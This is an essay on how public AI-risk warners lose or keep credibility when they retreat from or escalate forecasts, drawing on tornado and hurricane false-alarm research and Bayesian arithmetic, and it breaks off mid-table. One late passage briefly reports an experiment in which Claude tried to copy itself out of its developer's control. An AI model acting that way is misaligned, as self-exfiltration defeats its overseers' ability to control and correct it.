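# Reputational costs of reversing public urgency messaging on AI risk

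## What counts as a reversal, and what it can cost

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author and a former OpenAI employee, had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His research group, the AI Futures Project, replied to the press with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. According to that reply, he had moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace people at most cognitive tasks) from 2028 to December 2030.

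In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability, and its median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of that happening. A reversal is a public change in how urgent a speaker says a danger is. Kokotajlo's reversal was a retreat, a change from more urgent to less urgent. The opposite change is an escalation. The same forecasters made one before the end of the year, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027 after all.

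People who warn about AI worry that if they retreat, no one will listen when a later danger is real. Researchers who study disaster warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people trust later warnings less or respond to them less. Escalating may also damage a speaker's reputation, since someone who once reassured people now has to explain that reassurance. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from storms, laboratory tasks and public health, and it applies to AI only by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends heavily on the type of reversal.

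### Four different events

A warning is a false alarm in the strict sense only if the predicted event does not happen within the stated time and place. Kokotajlo's warning had not become one by January 2026, when 2027 was still a year off, but critics did not wait for the date to pass. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus took the change of date as enough to conclude that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

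A forecaster may also change a probability before any date has arrived, as Kokotajlo did. No prediction has failed at that point, and anyone who keeps taking in evidence will keep revising the forecast in both directions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of software engineering more than a year earlier. Outsiders can easily misjudge the size of such a change. As the AI Futures Project complained, several newspapers compared 2027, which was the mode (the single most likely year) of the original forecast, with a newer median, and this made the shift to later dates look larger than it was.

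An organisation can also change what it demands. *AI 2027* carried a notice that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In July 2026 the same group called for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date is the group's goal, not its forecast. A reader who takes 2027, 2030 and 2040 as three successive forecasts will mistake a new and arguably more urgent demand for a second retreat.

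Finally, an organisation may drop a commitment. Suppose a company promises to stop training its models once they reach some dangerous level of ability, and later withdraws the promise. The company made no forecast, so events cannot prove it wrong, but people who relied on the promise can complain that the company did not keep its word. A dropped commitment or a changed demand counts as a reversal to the extent that the audience learns from it that the speaker now takes the danger more seriously, or less seriously, than before.

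One announcement can do several of these things at once. A company that withdraws a promise because it now thinks the danger is remote has both retreated from its earlier position and broken its word. If trust falls afterwards, an observer cannot tell which of the two caused the drop.

### Warnings, events and the false-alarm ratio

Weather forecasters have exact terms for the first of these events, the date that passes. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, describes how the US National Weather Service judges its tornado warnings. Each warning names an area and a period, and the Service checks whether a tornado touched down there in that time.

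| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Missed event | All clear |

The false-alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all warnings:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

A hypothetical county has tornadoes on seven days in a year. The local office issues warnings on 20 days, and tornadoes follow on five of them. The other two tornado days come without warning. The false-alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%, but the office raised a false alarm on only about 4% of the 358 days without a tornado. If it warned more cautiously, on ten days with four hits, the ratio would improve to 60%, but it would miss three tornado days instead of two. Unless forecasting improves, reducing false alarms generally means missing more events.

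The invented county is fairly realistic. Over the five years before Trainor and colleagues published their study, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms.

A speaker who retreats or escalates is trying to change cells before the outcome is known. If the new view is right, a timely retreat avoids a false alarm, and a timely escalation turns what would have been a missed event into a hit. Even then, changing position may damage the speaker's reputation.

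### From the error to the lost response

A false alarm does practical harm only if the audience notices the error, thinks less of the speaker's competence or honesty, discounts the next warning as a result, and then does less about it than it otherwise would have. People who warn about crying wolf usually assume this whole sequence, while most studies examine only one or two of the steps.

In a study of tornado warnings, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone shortly after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010. Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from one to ten, 64.8% answered one or two, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of these areas. In the regression, a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents believed about false alarms, but the higher the ratio, the less likely they were to take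 protective action. Perhaps experiencing false alarms affected people's behavior even when they could not report it, or perhaps counties with high ratios differ in some other way that the survey missed. The response rate was 11%, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

Evidence on one link therefore does not establish the others. An experiment that tells every participant about the speaker's error cannot show whether they would have noticed it on their own. A survey that finds lower trust does not show that anyone ignored a warning. Compliance, meaning doing what a warning advises, can also fall for reasons other than disbelief. For example, a person may fully believe a warning but have nowhere to go.

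The second link needs to be divided further, because credibility has two parts. *We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) treats well-meaning inaccuracy and deception as distinct ways for a source to be unreliable. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* likewise measured a source's trustworthiness, expertise and bias separately.

Ordinary people also distinguish between reasonable warnings that don't come true and unjustified ones, though not always neatly. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm is, 41.1% described an event that did not occur as predicted, and their answers implied that the forecasters had had reason to warn. Another 35.2% described a warning without just cause. Some of these respondents had honest mistakes in mind, while one accused the forecasters of both dishonesty and incompetence, saying "they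 lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about". The phrase "cry wolf" is similarly ambiguous. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on AI warnings, points out that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use the phrase for anyone who openly raises an alarm that comes to nothing.

The four kinds of reversal plausibly affect the two parts, competence and honesty, differently. A missed date is mainly evidence about competence, and a dropped commitment is mainly evidence about honesty. Listeners could take a changed probability as a forecaster correcting himself or as an admission that he oversold his case. A reversal need not damage either part. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google fall far short of what *AI 2027* projected, but in the same piece he called the forecasters competent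 and honest.

### Who is listening

Naam reads forecasts closely and can tell a bad model from one made in bad faith, but not every audience is in that position. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was furious that the date had moved and felt he had been misled. After the escalation of November 2026, the commentator Zvi thought the new forecast somewhat too aggressive, but wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "past predictive failures are not what is important." These three reactions to one group's forecasts are too few to show how officials or commentators react in general, but they make a single figure for "lost credibility" look doubtful.

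The groups probably differ in how they judge a reversal. Fellow researchers can look up the full probability distribution, while most of the public sees only a headline with one year in it. A legislator who used a predicted date to argue for a bill is also embarrassed when the date moves. Funders may care more about a speaker's record over many forecasts, and unlike newspaper readers, they can end the speaker's work. These are inferences from each group's position, and testing them would require measuring each group separately.

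Audiences also differ in how burdensome a false alarm is relative to the loss it warns of. A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as answering an alarm, and neighbours for whom it would be only 10 times as bad. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protecting oneself divided by the loss that protection prevents. This ratio is 1% for the shepherd and 10% for the neighbours, so at a 5% chance of a wolf he should respond and they should stay in bed. They would be right to stay even if they trusted him completely, but to him their absence would look the same as lost credibility.

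A reversal may also damage the reputations of people who never gave the warning. The same essay describes AI researchers who keep quiet for fear that one failed alarm will "tank the credit of the movement" in the next round of dangers. Their fear doesn't establish that audiences punish a whole field for one member's error, but audiences can mistake one member's views for another's. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers attributed to Kokotajlo a set of default numbers on the group's website that belonged to his colleague Eli Lifland, whose timelines were longer.

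Warning alongside others can also protect a warner. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one to warn. The finding is mainly about what warners expect, so it shows that fear of reputational damage already suppresses some warnings, whatever the damage turns out to be.

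### Why AI warnings are hard to score

Warnings about AI can seldom be checked the way tornado warnings can. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and anyone with the records can then classify it as correct or as a false alarm.

Many warnings are probabilistic. Someone who gives a 5% chance of disaster is saying that it will probably not happen. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises asking what probability the warning carried before dismissing the person who gave it. Someone who issues 20 independent warnings at 5% each, and is right about every probability, still has a 36% chance of seeing no disaster. But a charlatan could produce the same record, and *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* concedes that nobody wants to excuse an alarmist for arbitrarily many alarms. It proposes collecting and scoring long records of forecasts. How much a single failure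 should reduce belief in the forecaster can be calculated, and it depends on the probability stated.

The largest AI warnings concern a single future event, so they lack a long record to judge them by. Collins and Hahn distinguish two ways listeners judge a source. In outcome-based updating, the listener checks claims against what happened and, over many claims, arrives at a true estimate of the source's reliability. When the outcome is unknown or the event is singular, this doesn't work, but the listener can use expectation-based updating, which judges the source by how plausible the claim seemed at first. A listener who does this and finds talk of AI catastrophe absurd will trust the speaker less as soon as the warning is made, years before any predicted date could pass. Hedging may not help much. Across six experiments, Collins and Hahn found no clear evidence that phrases such as "I might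 be wrong, but I think" protected a speaker who made an improbable claim.

People disagree even about how accurate *AI 2027* has been so far. Naam holds that the gap between the scenario and real-world performance is widening, citing the length of tasks AI can complete in actual research work. Lifland and colleagues hold that AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as their scenario had projected for five months later, citing an outside estimate of the pace at Anthropic. These are different measures, so a listener has to decide which one the warning was about before judging whether it is coming true.

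Lastly, a warning that people heed may prevent the disaster it predicted, and less informed observers will then count it as a false alarm. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027, and in the same post they urged AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies do so and 2027 ends without the AI in question, the forecast will fit none of the four cells, and anyone who resented the pause will be able to claim that there was never any danger.

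## How much credibility a failed warning should cost

An invented example shows how far a single failed warning should lower a listener's trust in the warner.

### One failure, worked through

A listener has no record to go on, so she gives even odds that a warner is reliable. When a reliable warner gives a hedged warning, the event follows 40% of the time. When an unreliable one does, it follows 10% of the time. Weighting the two cases by her trust in the warner, she puts the risk at

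0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The event does not happen. A reliable warner would fail like this 60% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time, so the failure counts somewhat against the warner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount:

P(reliable, given the failure) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

If she then hears another hedged warning from the same person, she should put the risk at 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 22%, which is barely lower than before.

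Suppose instead that the warner claims to be 95% sure, and that a reliable warner who says this is right 95% of the time. An unreliable one is still right 10% of the time. After the first warning, the listener puts the risk at 52.5%. Because a reliable warner would rarely be wrong, her trust falls to 0.025 / 0.475, or about 5%, when the event does not happen. After a second, equally confident warning, she puts the risk at only about 14%.

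| | Hedged warning (40%) | Confident warning (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk she sees after the first warning | 25% | 52.5% |
| Her trust in the warner if it comes true | 80% | 90% |
| Her trust in the warner if it fails | 40% | 5% |
| Risk she sees at the next warning, after a failure | 22% | 14% |

If her cost-loss ratio is 0.2, she acts on the second hedged warning and ignores the second confident one.

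The confident claim did produce more than twice as much belief at first, but the extra belief made no difference to this listener, who would have acted at 25% anyway. A listener with a cost-loss ratio of 0.4, however, would have acted only on the confident warning. A warner who hedges may keep his respect for years without ever getting him to act, because even after one hedged warning came true, the next would imply a risk of only 34%.

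So a warner whose evidence supports only a 40% probability has some reason to say 95%. Four times in ten the event will happen, and the listener's trust will rise to 90%, compared with 80% after an honest statement. The other six times, trust will fall to 5%, compared with 40% after an honest statement.

Hedging protects a warner only briefly at these rates. After a second hedged failure, the listener's trust is 31% and the next warning implies a risk of 19%, just below her threshold for acting. Each failure multiplies the odds that the warner is reliable by the ratio of a reliable warner's failure rate to an unreliable one's. That ratio is 2/3 for the hedged warnings, 1/18 for the confident ones, and close to one for the kind of warning in Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. If a reliable warner's warnings come true 5% of the time and an unreliable one's 1%,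 a single failure should lower trust from 50% to 49%.

Real listeners may well punish a failed warning more than this. Caviola and colleagues found that even judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the risk did not materialise. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew. Some of the drop may not be bias, though, because someone who cannot see the warner's evidence has to infer its quality partly from the result. That is why the listener in the example was right to think a little less of the warner.

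### Forecasts that move before their date

When a forecaster retreats before any date has passed, as Kokotajlo did, the listener has only the movement of the forecast to judge.

A forecaster who has already taken in everything he knows cannot tell beforehand which way the next piece of news will point. *Threshold Martingale* (2021) states the condition formally. If X is the forecast and t is today, then

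E(X at t+1, given everything up to t) = X at t

Today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be less worried next year should be less worried now.

A sound forecast need not rise as often as it falls. Lewis (2023) explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. The expected change must be zero, but a small chance of a large move in one direction can balance a large chance of a small move in the other. Forecasts of whether something will happen by a given date typically behave like this. If an event has a 10% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs within ten years is 65%. That falls to 61% after one year without the event, 57% after two, and 10% by the start of the last year. The forecaster could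 have said in advance that each fall was likely, and he made no mistake, because each year there was also a 10% chance that the event would occur and the forecast would jump to 100%.

Forecast dates drift for the same reason. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, so even an honest forecaster's median tends to move later. How fast it should move depends on the forecast. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years has a median ten years away. After a year without AGI, 19 years remain and his median is nine and a half years away, which is six months later than the date he first gave.

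A forecaster whose date for AGI moves back a full year every year must think AGI is no nearer than it was a year earlier. A constant 10% annual chance has this effect, since the median stays about six and a half years away for as long as AGI hasn't arrived. A constant chance is a coherent way to forecast the decay of a radioactive atom, but a strange way to forecast AI for anyone whose case rests on measured progress. If he believed that progress was bringing AGI closer, each year's evidence must have fallen short of his expectations by enough to offset the year that had passed. One such year is bad luck, but after many he should have learned to expect the shortfall and moved his date further out in a single step.

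A listener can estimate how much a failed warning should count against a forecaster. Someone whose median forecast for AGI is always 20 years away gives a 50% chance to the next 20 years passing without it. A common complaint is that AGI has seemed a couple of decades off since the 1950s. If one forecaster had said so for 70 years, he would have given about a 9% chance to AGI not arriving in that time. This would count against him, though less than the jokes about it suggest, and no single forecaster made all those predictions. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as one reason for doubt that some well-known individuals with short timelines have made aggressive predictions before and been wrong. That objection is stronger the more confident those earlier predictions were. It is weaker against Kokotajlo's 2026 forecasts, which moved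 both later and earlier.

The same issue arises when warnings escalate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, so someone who keeps getting more worried should suspect an error. He allows an exception when the danger depends on something likely but not yet certain. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by some date and would then carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. Their overall risk estimate today is 4%, and they can consistently predict that it will probably rise to 5% when AGI arrives. But someone who confidently expects to be very worried in five years should already be fairly worried. If their estimate today is 4%, they can give at most an 8% chance to it ever reaching 50%, because otherwise the average of their future estimates would exceed 4%.

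People also disagree about how often a good forecast should change. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a well-maintained estimate of the probability of catastrophe should change often and by small amounts. A commenter asked why such an estimate should follow Brownian motion when real events have a structure. The objection seems right, though limited. The martingale condition allows many small changes, but it also allows long stable periods with an occasional large change, and a forecaster whose estimate hardly changes for two years may have had nothing important to learn. There are therefore only weak grounds for calling a forecaster careful for revising often, or careless for making a single large revision.

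### The shepherd and his neighbours

A listener can apply all of this correctly and still ignore an alarm. Katja Grace's *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* considers the problem from the warner's side. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as answering an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to stop one wolf. Grace blames the audience for treating the first false alarm as a disgrace.

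The reply to Grace's essay gives the neighbours a cost-loss ratio of 1:10, against the shepherd's 1:100, so by the same reasoning they should tolerate only nine false alarms. The shepherd may still find it worthwhile to raise a twentieth, even though answering it isn't worthwhile for them. Nobody then comes to the twenty-first, even if there is a wolf. Better record-keeping, which Grace proposes as a remedy, would only give the neighbours more reason to stay away.

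*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) compares the cost of responding to a warning with the loss from ignoring a real wolf. Six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, to protect three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The village's cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. If he gave every warning at 10%, nine in ten would be false alarms, and the villagers should still respond to all of them. In the story, they give up at a false-alarm ratio of about 67%. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational his neighbours were.

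They then work out what the boy should do about neighbours like that. In their simplest model the villagers' rate of compliance equals the boy's threshold for warning, so that if he shouts at any risk above 30%, they come 30% of the time. All levels of risk are equally common, and answering an alarm costs almost nothing compared with losing sheep. Writing p for the threshold, the village's average loss, as a share of the loss from a wolf attack, is

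1/2 − p(1 − p²)/2

This is smallest when p = 1/√3, or about 58%. The boy should stay silent at 20% and at 50%, even though a response would be well worth it each time, because shouting then would lose him the response he needs at 80%. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

The rest of the paper weakens this apparent mathematical case for AI researchers to save their credibility for an undeniable danger. Raising the threshold helps most when high-confidence forecasts are fairly frequent and the audience is only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, it can cut the expected cost by more than half. When confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant, it cuts the expected cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the warner can hardly ever give. Warnings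 of AI catastrophe seem closer to this second situation. Someone who waits until he is almost sure may get the evidence too late to use it. All these figures also depend on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, and Roulston and Smith say forecasters understand the real link poorly.

They prefer that the forecaster state the probability and let each listener compare it with his own cost-loss ratio. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) later reported an experiment on a related game. Stating the probability protects the shepherd's reputation, but it doesn't protect the flock if he cannot fight a wolf alone. To get help when the probability is only 5%, he has to make it easier for his neighbours to come out or convince them that they too have more to lose than they thought. A campaigner who wants a government to halt AI development is in much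 the same position, since the government and the companies would bear most of the cost of the halt.

### Warnings about an unknown threshold

Some warnings fail repeatedly because nobody knows where the danger starts. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor objects that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor advises against each higher dose, and the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor could have avoided the false alarms only by saying nothing until the patient reached the fatal dose, and he didn't know what that dose was.

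Each failed warning in the wolf example made the next one less alarming, but with the drug a failed warning can make the next one more alarming. If the doctor knew that one of the four doses would kill but had no idea which, the risk would be 25% at the first dose, 33% at the second, 50% at the third and 100% at the last. The patient's contempt for the doctor would grow with each dose survived, even as the danger increased.

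Alexander thinks critics of AI safety are repeating the patient's mistake. In the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, some critics said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, and had been wrong both times. He answers that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, so it makes sense to check at each new size, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

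The argument applies only to a danger that grows as the process goes on and becomes almost certain at some point. Alexander acknowledges this limit with a character, Penny Panic, who predicts before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each term, so her failed predictions should count fully against her. Alexander imagines a listener who thinks the chance is negligible but trusts Penny's judgment as much as his own, so when she says 90%, he settles on 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, the listener should lower his estimate to 0.09%.

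The argument for forgiving a failed warning also requires that the warner gave a low probability at each step. Alexander's example is the fear that a new shipment of weapons to Ukraine would provoke a nuclear strike. Suppose a listener starts with even odds between a theory in which each shipment has a 2% chance of provoking a strike and one in which the chance is zero. Three shipments without a strike lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%, and lowering it to 10% would take about 109. If the chance in the first theory were 50% per shipment, three would lower its probability to 11%.

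Without these conditions, the argument would excuse any number of failed warnings. People who gave no probability could always say afterwards that they meant a small one, and if they named no point by which the harm should have appeared, they could say the threshold lies a little further on. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, but a critic would want an endpoint that can be checked sooner. The argument would also be much stronger if its premise matched the warning. Nearly everyone can agree that AI will become powerful if progress continues long enough, but the two sides dispute whether it must eventually become catastrophic. To someone who expects advanced AI to be controllable, a warning of extinction is more like the warning about Penny's dictatorship than the one about an overdose.

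A proposed threshold can also be too low from the start. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, recommended that strict rules begin with models trained on 10^23 operations. It thought models in this class could threaten humanity's existence if their goals departed badly from what their makers intended. By one estimate, Meta had already passed that level with Llama 2-70B, a model that anyone could download. No prediction failed, because nobody had predicted that a model of this size would cause a disaster. But the mistake was visible when the proposal came out, and the difficulty of finding the right threshold does not excuse it.

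### A reputation held in common

The people discussed so far each had their own track record of warnings. In 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks from technology, worried that the whole field was acquiring a shared track record. Prominent AI scientists and chief executives were endorsing warnings of extinction, and political leaders were promising to take them seriously. He was pleased, but thought the campaign might have been "too successful too soon".

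He thought AI capable of such harm was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. From talking to colleagues outside the field, he thought the public was hearing a much shorter timeline. If he was right, people in 2028 would look back on five years of useful products and ordinary harms, with nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would seem silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Yet the real danger might be just beginning, and the people whose help the field needed most would be harder to persuade than if they had never heard the warning.

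He advised saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come and that it may well take more than a decade. The next step was to explain that work should start anyway because dangerous AI might arrive sooner, choices made now have long-lasting effects, and the problems need years of attention. He also urged his colleagues not to antagonise researchers who concentrate on AI's present harms, because in five years they would probably look like the ones who had been right.

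One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if its most dangerous forms were decades off. People in 2033 would see that the technology was important and becoming more so, and would be unlikely to mock those who had worried about it ten years before. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another commenter countered that impressive systems that help people and do them no visible harm will make the technology look safe, and the public will conclude that the doomsayers tried to hold up something wonderful. Both may be right, because visible progress can support the claim that AI will be powerful while years of harmless use weaken the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, at least for people who never heard why the danger might come late.

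Another commenter argued that campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and of climate disaster since the 1990s, and many people still take them seriously although the worst has not happened. Someone else added the American dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. They said opponents of repeal had made specific predictions that proved almost entirely false and had suffered no serious consequences. Both commenters chose their cases from memory, and movements that lost their audience are easy to forget, so these examples show only that a field can survive such failures. The first commenter asked for a systematic historical study, which would be far better evidence.

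How much one person's failed warning should count against his colleagues depends on how much of their reasoning they share. If ten forecasters all extrapolate the same trend and it breaks, one missed date is evidence against all ten, but if they reached similar conclusions by separate routes, it is evidence only against the one who missed. Likewise, ten signatures on a letter are much weaker evidence than ten independent warnings if the signatories all relied on the same argument. Members of a field who want to be judged separately should therefore not present their agreement as though each had reached the conclusion independently.

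### Confident and hedged warnings

A January 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum examined whether people worried about AI safety had cried wolf. Its author had often heard the charge, including from the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, but never with a specific failed prediction attached. A public request on Twitter for such predictions produced none that met the author's admittedly strict standard. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the author's followers were mostly sympathetic. It did show that critics commonly mistook calls for regulation for predictions of disaster. They also counted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among those who had cried wolf, although his 2023 estimate of five to 20 years for smarter-than-human AI cannot be judged a false alarm before 2043.

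The post also addressed the comparison with Y2K. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and people feared that banks, power grids and even nuclear weapons would malfunction when 1999 became 2000. Governments spent billions on repairs, and according to the post, those repairs were the reason almost nothing went wrong, though the episode came to be remembered as a panic. Programmers had worked on the problem for over a decade before the public noticed it, a United Nations centre tracked preparations around the world, and the United States and Russia cooperated to keep glitches in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war.

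By Bayes' rule, a warner should lose little credibility when nothing happens because precautions worked. If precautions prevent nine in ten disasters in the hedged-warning example, the disasters a reliable warner predicts occur 4% of the time and those an unreliable one predicts occur 1% of the time. When nothing happens, the listener's trust should fall only from 50% to 49%, instead of to 40% as it would without precautions. But she has to know that the precautions worked. The post doesn't compare places that made many repairs with places that made few, which would help distinguish an averted harm from an expensive false alarm. Y2K is also a poor guide to AI because, as the post points out, engineers knew how to fix the date problem and governments were confident of success well before the deadline, whereas researchers have no agreed method for controlling an AI more capable than themselves.

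The post concluded that the main charge against the field was not yet fair, but would become fair if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared within ten years at most. To limit the damage, it advised forecasters to stress their uncertainty and campaigners to say that their proposals guard against a catastrophe that is possible rather than certain. It also suggested, more tentatively, making fewer and less specific forecasts. That would certainly reduce the number of visible failures, but it would do so by making warnings harder to check, and listeners who noticed would have good reason to give those warnings less weight.

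The advice to hedge met the strongest objection. A commenter replied that urgent political action is very hard to win if every statement dwells on uncertainty, and that overconfidence loses credibility mainly with technical people, while the public and policymakers are the ones who now matter. A participant in the same thread said that many people will accept a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI, and so preferred to state a personal estimate of about 90% and accept the embarrassment if it proved wrong. Such a warning is confident but, if sincere, also honest. In a separate exchange, a commenter writing as simeon c went further and defended giving up some accuracy to reach more people. He argued that no social movement has ever been well calibrated, and his impression was that exaggeration had probably not hurt the campaigns on climate change and animal welfare.

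Much of this disagreement depends on the listener's cost-loss ratio. Someone who needs to see a 40% risk before acting will ignore the hedged warning in the worked example and act on the confident one, so the objectors are right that hedging can fail with such people. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether politicians are like this. The objectors also treat the campaign as if it needed to succeed only once. If the danger may arrive only after several warnings, the next warner has just the 5% trust left after a confident failure. The fact that a movement survived its exaggerations also doesn't show that they helped it.

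Overstating a warning can damage a person's reputation for honesty as well as competence. Commenters on the January post argued about a social-media account that had publicised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to copy itself out of the company's control. The account had not mentioned that the researchers set up the situation to provoke such behaviour. One commenter defended the omission as normal in a short summary. Another replied that readers are free to notice such omissions and conclude that the author cares more about hurting AI than about the truth.

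Some direct evidence favours hedging. In another of their studies, Caviola and colleagues told participants about someone who had warned of a risk that never materialised. Participants found the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warning had included an estimate of how likely the risk was. This result concerns how people judge a warner afterwards, while the commenter who wanted urgent political action was concerned with what people do beforehand.

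## What people did after hurricane and tornado false alarms

Participants in that study gave their opinion of a warner but had no second warning to act on. Researchers have asked people in hurricane and tornado areas, who get repeated warnings, whether they evacuated or took shelter.

### Two evacuations in one summer

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina twice ordered the evacuation of almost the same coastal areas, for Hurricane Bertha in July and for Hurricane Fran at the end of the summer. Some residents drove inland, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina, and South Carolina suffered mostly wind damage.

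Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, surveyed 128 residents in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (Dow 1998) reported that 42% evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The share should have fallen if people had learned from Bertha to ignore evacuation orders.

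About 76% of residents made the same choice both times. The three percentages imply that about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while about 3% did the reverse. These estimates are rough because the sample may have included people who were in the area for only one storm. Still, very few people seem to have acted like the villagers in the fable by leaving for the first storm and staying for the second.

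However, Fran was the stronger storm, which by itself would have led more people to evacuate. Perhaps 70% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never threatened the state. In that case, the false alarm over Bertha kept a tenth of the residents at home, and the survey could not have detected this. To rule it out, Dow and Cutter would have needed to survey a similar stretch of coast that faced Fran but had not evacuated for Bertha.

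When asked whether they would evacuate for another hurricane, 48% of people said it depended, about a third said yes and 21% said no. (Dow's own conclusions put those who said no at almost a third, so the size of this group is uncertain.) Only a few of those who said no mentioned storms that had missed, with comments such as "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Their most common reason was that they thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran, so most of them had been unwilling to leave before either storm missed.

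Some people stayed because of traffic, not because they doubted the warning. The only road off Hilton Head jammed during the Bertha evacuation. Residents who waited for it to clear then learned that the storm would pass well to the north, and they never left.

Although false alarms had apparently changed few decisions, Dow thought officials had lost credibility. Earlier research had found that public officials' actions were among the strongest influences on whether people evacuated. In 1996 only about 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, against 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Of those who said a future decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on an official order. Yet evacuees named the governor's order about as often as media reports as the main thing that had convinced them to leave. Many people evidently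 checked the storm for themselves, then followed an order from an office they did not consider especially reliable.

Little evidence suggests that the false alarms caused this loss of credibility. Dow compared her results with earlier studies, and she did not report that the governor's standing fell between Bertha and Fran. In the same years, cable television and the internet were giving residents direct access to forecasts. People who can follow a storm's track at home have less need for an official to interpret it, even if they think the official is honest and competent.

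### The same coast three years later

In September 1999 South Carolina ordered another evacuation, for Hurricane Floyd. About half a million residents left, and 100-mile journeys sometimes took more than 15 hours. Floyd also came ashore north of the state. The governor apologised for the state's handling of the evacuation, and much of the public criticism was about its failure to open both sides of the main highway to outbound traffic.

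Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, surveyed 536 coastal households by telephone and found that 64% had evacuated, the highest rate reported in the state since Hurricane Hugo in 1989. They also wrote to people in Horry County whom they had interviewed the year before. The 123 who replied had by then faced six storms in just over three years.

| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Evacuated |
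|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
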